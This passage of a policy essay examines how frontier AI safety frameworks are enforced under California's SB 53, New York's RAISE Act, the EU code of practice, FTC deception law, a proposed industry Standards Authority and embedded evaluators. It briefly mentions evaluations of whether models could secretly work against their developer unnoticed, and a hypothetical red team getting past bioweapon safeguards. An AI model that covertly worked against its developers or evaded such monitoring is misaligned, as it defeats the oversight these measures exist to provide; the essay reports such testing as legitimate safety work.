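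The company still decides how strict its framework is. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds and safeguards, but a company can comply however high it sets its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

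Companies have also separated their voluntary promises from the documents they publish to comply with SB 53. According to the news site TensorFeed, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, the company can argue that breaking it doesn't violate SB 53.

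New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Audits could matter more than a larger fine, because California can't punish a breach that nobody reports. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework won't object if that framework is weak.

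Congress could override all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, according to ARI. ARI wants federal minimum standards for every framework. It also says that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Preventing a release is a stronger form of enforcement than anything in the state laws, but developers can't prepare to meet criteria that haven't been published.

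### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they are meeting these requirements by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

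A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, set in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It gives the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

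Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law. It has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. If a company has signed, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code, and must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

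The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

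These powers are only four months old, so there is little record of their use. Under the code, each signatory also proposes its own acceptable level of risk. But unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can tell a company that its framework isn't good enough.

### What happens when a company breaks its framework

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue uses the same framework in both places. In it, the company promises not to release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons until an outside red team has tried for 40 hours to get past the safeguards and failed. A new model crosses that threshold, and the red team gets past the safeguards in three hours. The company releases the model anyway and says publicly that it followed its framework.

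In California, the company may have broken SB 53 twice, by not following its framework and by making a materially false statement about it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he or she would first have to find out, probably from an employee or a member of the red team. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. If the court counts two violations, the maximum is $2 million, which this company earns in about 53 minutes. SB 53 doesn't expressly give anyone the power to take the model off the market.

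The company could also defend itself by arguing that the framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, or that its public statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The red team's result would make the second defence difficult here, but real frameworks are seldom as precise as this one.

In the EU, a company that has signed the code doesn't automatically break the law by breaking its own framework. The Commission would have to decide whether the company had failed in its duty under the Act to assess and reduce severe risks, and the breach would be strong evidence that it had. The Commission could demand the red team's report, test the safeguards, and require the company to fix them or withdraw the model. It could also fine the company up to $600 million, 300 times the Californian total, though the company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

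If the company had never promised the 40-hour test, it could release the same model with the same poor safeguards without breaking its framework, and California would have much less to enforce. The EU could still act, because the duty to reduce severe risks doesn't depend on what the company promised.

### Broken promises as deception

A company may also break consumer protection law if it misleads people about safety. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that the claim mattered to the customer's decisions. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them.

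This theory would work best against a company that claimed to have run safety tests it never ran, if a bank or hospital relied on that claim when buying the model. It is weaker for a broken promise about biological weapons, because that promise matters less to most customers. A promise also isn't deceptive just because the company later changes its mind, especially if it announces the change.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it. State attorneys general can use their own states' consumer protection laws. The group of attorneys general that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack threatened to do this.

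Punishing broken promises might also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic's safety roadmap is already non-binding, so a deception case over a missed goal would be hard to win. The threat of such a case is therefore more useful for keeping companies honest about what they have done than for making them commit to more.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation isn't an accusation, and this one will test the deception theory only if the FTC compares what the companies promised with what they did.

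### Plans for stricter laws

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI companies operating there. It published a review of the Medicare portal breach the same day. In Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian law firm lists six proposed duties:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment
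- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish and maintain a safety framework
- adapt to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not published a bill or a start date. It also has not decided which companies the law will cover, how quickly they must report an incident, or how large the penalties will be. Because Australia is a small market, a developer might withdraw a model rather than accept an intrusive test, though this is less likely if other countries require the same test.

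California may also go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI in designing its own successors. If adopted, these measures would fix the main weaknesses of SB 53.

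Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both could help enforce testing standards if a later law requires companies to use such auditors.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the powers missing in Britain, including legal access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a model. UK AISI isn't asking for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", though the best practice it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

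### How FINRA disciplines brokers

The heads of the three leading developers have proposed different kinds of regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The three companies have pursued Hassabis's proposal.

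FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. The law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to be a member.

Suppose FINRA suspects that a broker is repeatedly trading a retired couple's savings just to earn commissions. Its staff can demand the broker's records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If the broker doesn't settle, the staff file a complaint. A panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, then hears the case and can fine the broker, suspend them, or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

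The threat of expulsion works because a broker can't carry on its business without FINRA. The law doesn't give FINRA the final say, however. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described it in detail. Developers would fund the body and the US government would back it. A board with a majority of independent experts would oversee tests for hacking, biological weapons and deception. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

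The plan for a standards body that emerged in September has no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, but most of the details come from unnamed people.

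*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the fullest account of these details. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify independent auditors, and work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This last task could be especially useful because it might settle what phrases such as "as appropriate" require.

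| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms selling securities to the public | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | None planned |
| Investigation | Can demand records and testimony | Whether it will run its own tests is undecided |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No powers set out |

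*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) confirms that reports of the plan did not set out any enforcement powers. The founders could create some by contract. Each member might agree to pay a fine if an independent panel found that it had released a model without the agreed tests, and a court could then enforce the agreement. But a company could refuse to sign, or leave when the contract expired, whereas a stockbroker can't opt out of its industry's rules and stay in business.

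The Authority would overlap with two existing bodies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which describes good practice but doesn't test models or enforce anything. The Authority would be a more active version of the Forum, initially backed by fewer companies. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations without solving the problem.

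CAISI already tests models for the US government. Some members of the group planning the Authority think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests, but they haven't settled who would do what. CAISI has a small budget and could use the help. However, a test run by the developers' own organisation wouldn't replace one run by a government, particularly if the two disagreed about releasing a model.

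The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but according to 李, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Official backing could still come later, perhaps once the Authority has shown that its tests work.

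The companies don't appear to have launched the Authority by early December 2026. In September, the planning group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and some of them hadn't been approached.

### Safety standards or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

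Cohere has an interest in saying so, since its framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. But it signed the Paris call in November, so it doesn't oppose every common standard. The concern is also reasonable. If the Authority required a million-dollar test before each release, the cost would be trivial for Google but might not be for a small competitor.

Hassabis's July proposal partly addressed this objection by exempting start-ups and giving independent experts a majority on the board, with places for open-source developers. The Authority's founders haven't said whether they will keep these protections. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but if their models become capable enough, they could later be subject to standards that their competitors wrote.

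American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to, even when they say the agreement is for safety. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court ruled that they weren't immune from an antitrust claim. In an earlier case, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

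Courts are usually more tolerant of technical standards, because these often benefit buyers. An agreement on how to report test results would probably raise few problems. It is legally riskier for members to agree not to release models above a certain level of ability, because this limits what companies sell, even though that same limit would make the promise valuable for safety.

The loss of federal oversight makes this problem worse. Courts have exempted some stock exchange rules from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them closely, and an unsupervised Authority couldn't rely on the same argument. The FTC enforces both antitrust law and the ban on deception, so it could in principle pursue a company that breaks a safety promise, but also a group of companies that make one together. The companies would need clear guidance from the government, or an exemption from Congress, before they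 could agree to hold models back without risking an antitrust case.

Supporters reply that the industry has the money and expertise that governments lack. Hassabis said that funding for large-scale tests would have to come mostly from companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but acknowledged that it left questions unanswered. The argument about money is convincing, but it supports an industry levy just as well as industry control, because developers could pay for tests that a government or an independent board designs.

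### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this kind of scrutiny, and Altman pledged to match it.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that it isn't enough for outsiders to test only the final version of a model shortly before release, as they have often done. Such a test couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company monitors all internal use of the model or responds properly to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it now does embedded evaluation at OpenAI, but the events of that summer support it.

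Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

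Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. This arrangement followed a dispute, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it might expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

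thezvi quotes the terms of OpenAI's November agreements with its four evaluators:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice, and publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
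- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions affected its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI could keep an employee's warning that Apollo can't establish independently out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

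Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these conditions would make it easy for the company to hide problems. They considered the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but the terms support much of their criticism. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI plans broader work with Transluce in early 2027, so access may improve.

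Both companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator may worry that it won't be invited back if it publishes a harsh report, even if it takes no money from the company. The planned Standards Authority might create another conflict of interest, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. If she took the post, she would advise the body that certifies organisations like her own.

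An evaluator can make the laws easier to enforce, even though it can't fine a company or stop a release. If METR publicly reported that Anthropic had ignored the framework it published under SB 53, California's attorney general would have evidence that is otherwise very hard to get. The current projects at OpenAI are less likely to produce such evidence.

Australia may turn this kind of access into a legal duty. A parliamentary committee's final report recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). A company that trains its models outside Australia could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Companies would have to hand over information about possible unauthorised activity, and the committee wanted to stop regulators from using that information to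 penalise them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This should make companies more willing to report problems early, without protecting them if someone else finds the evidence.
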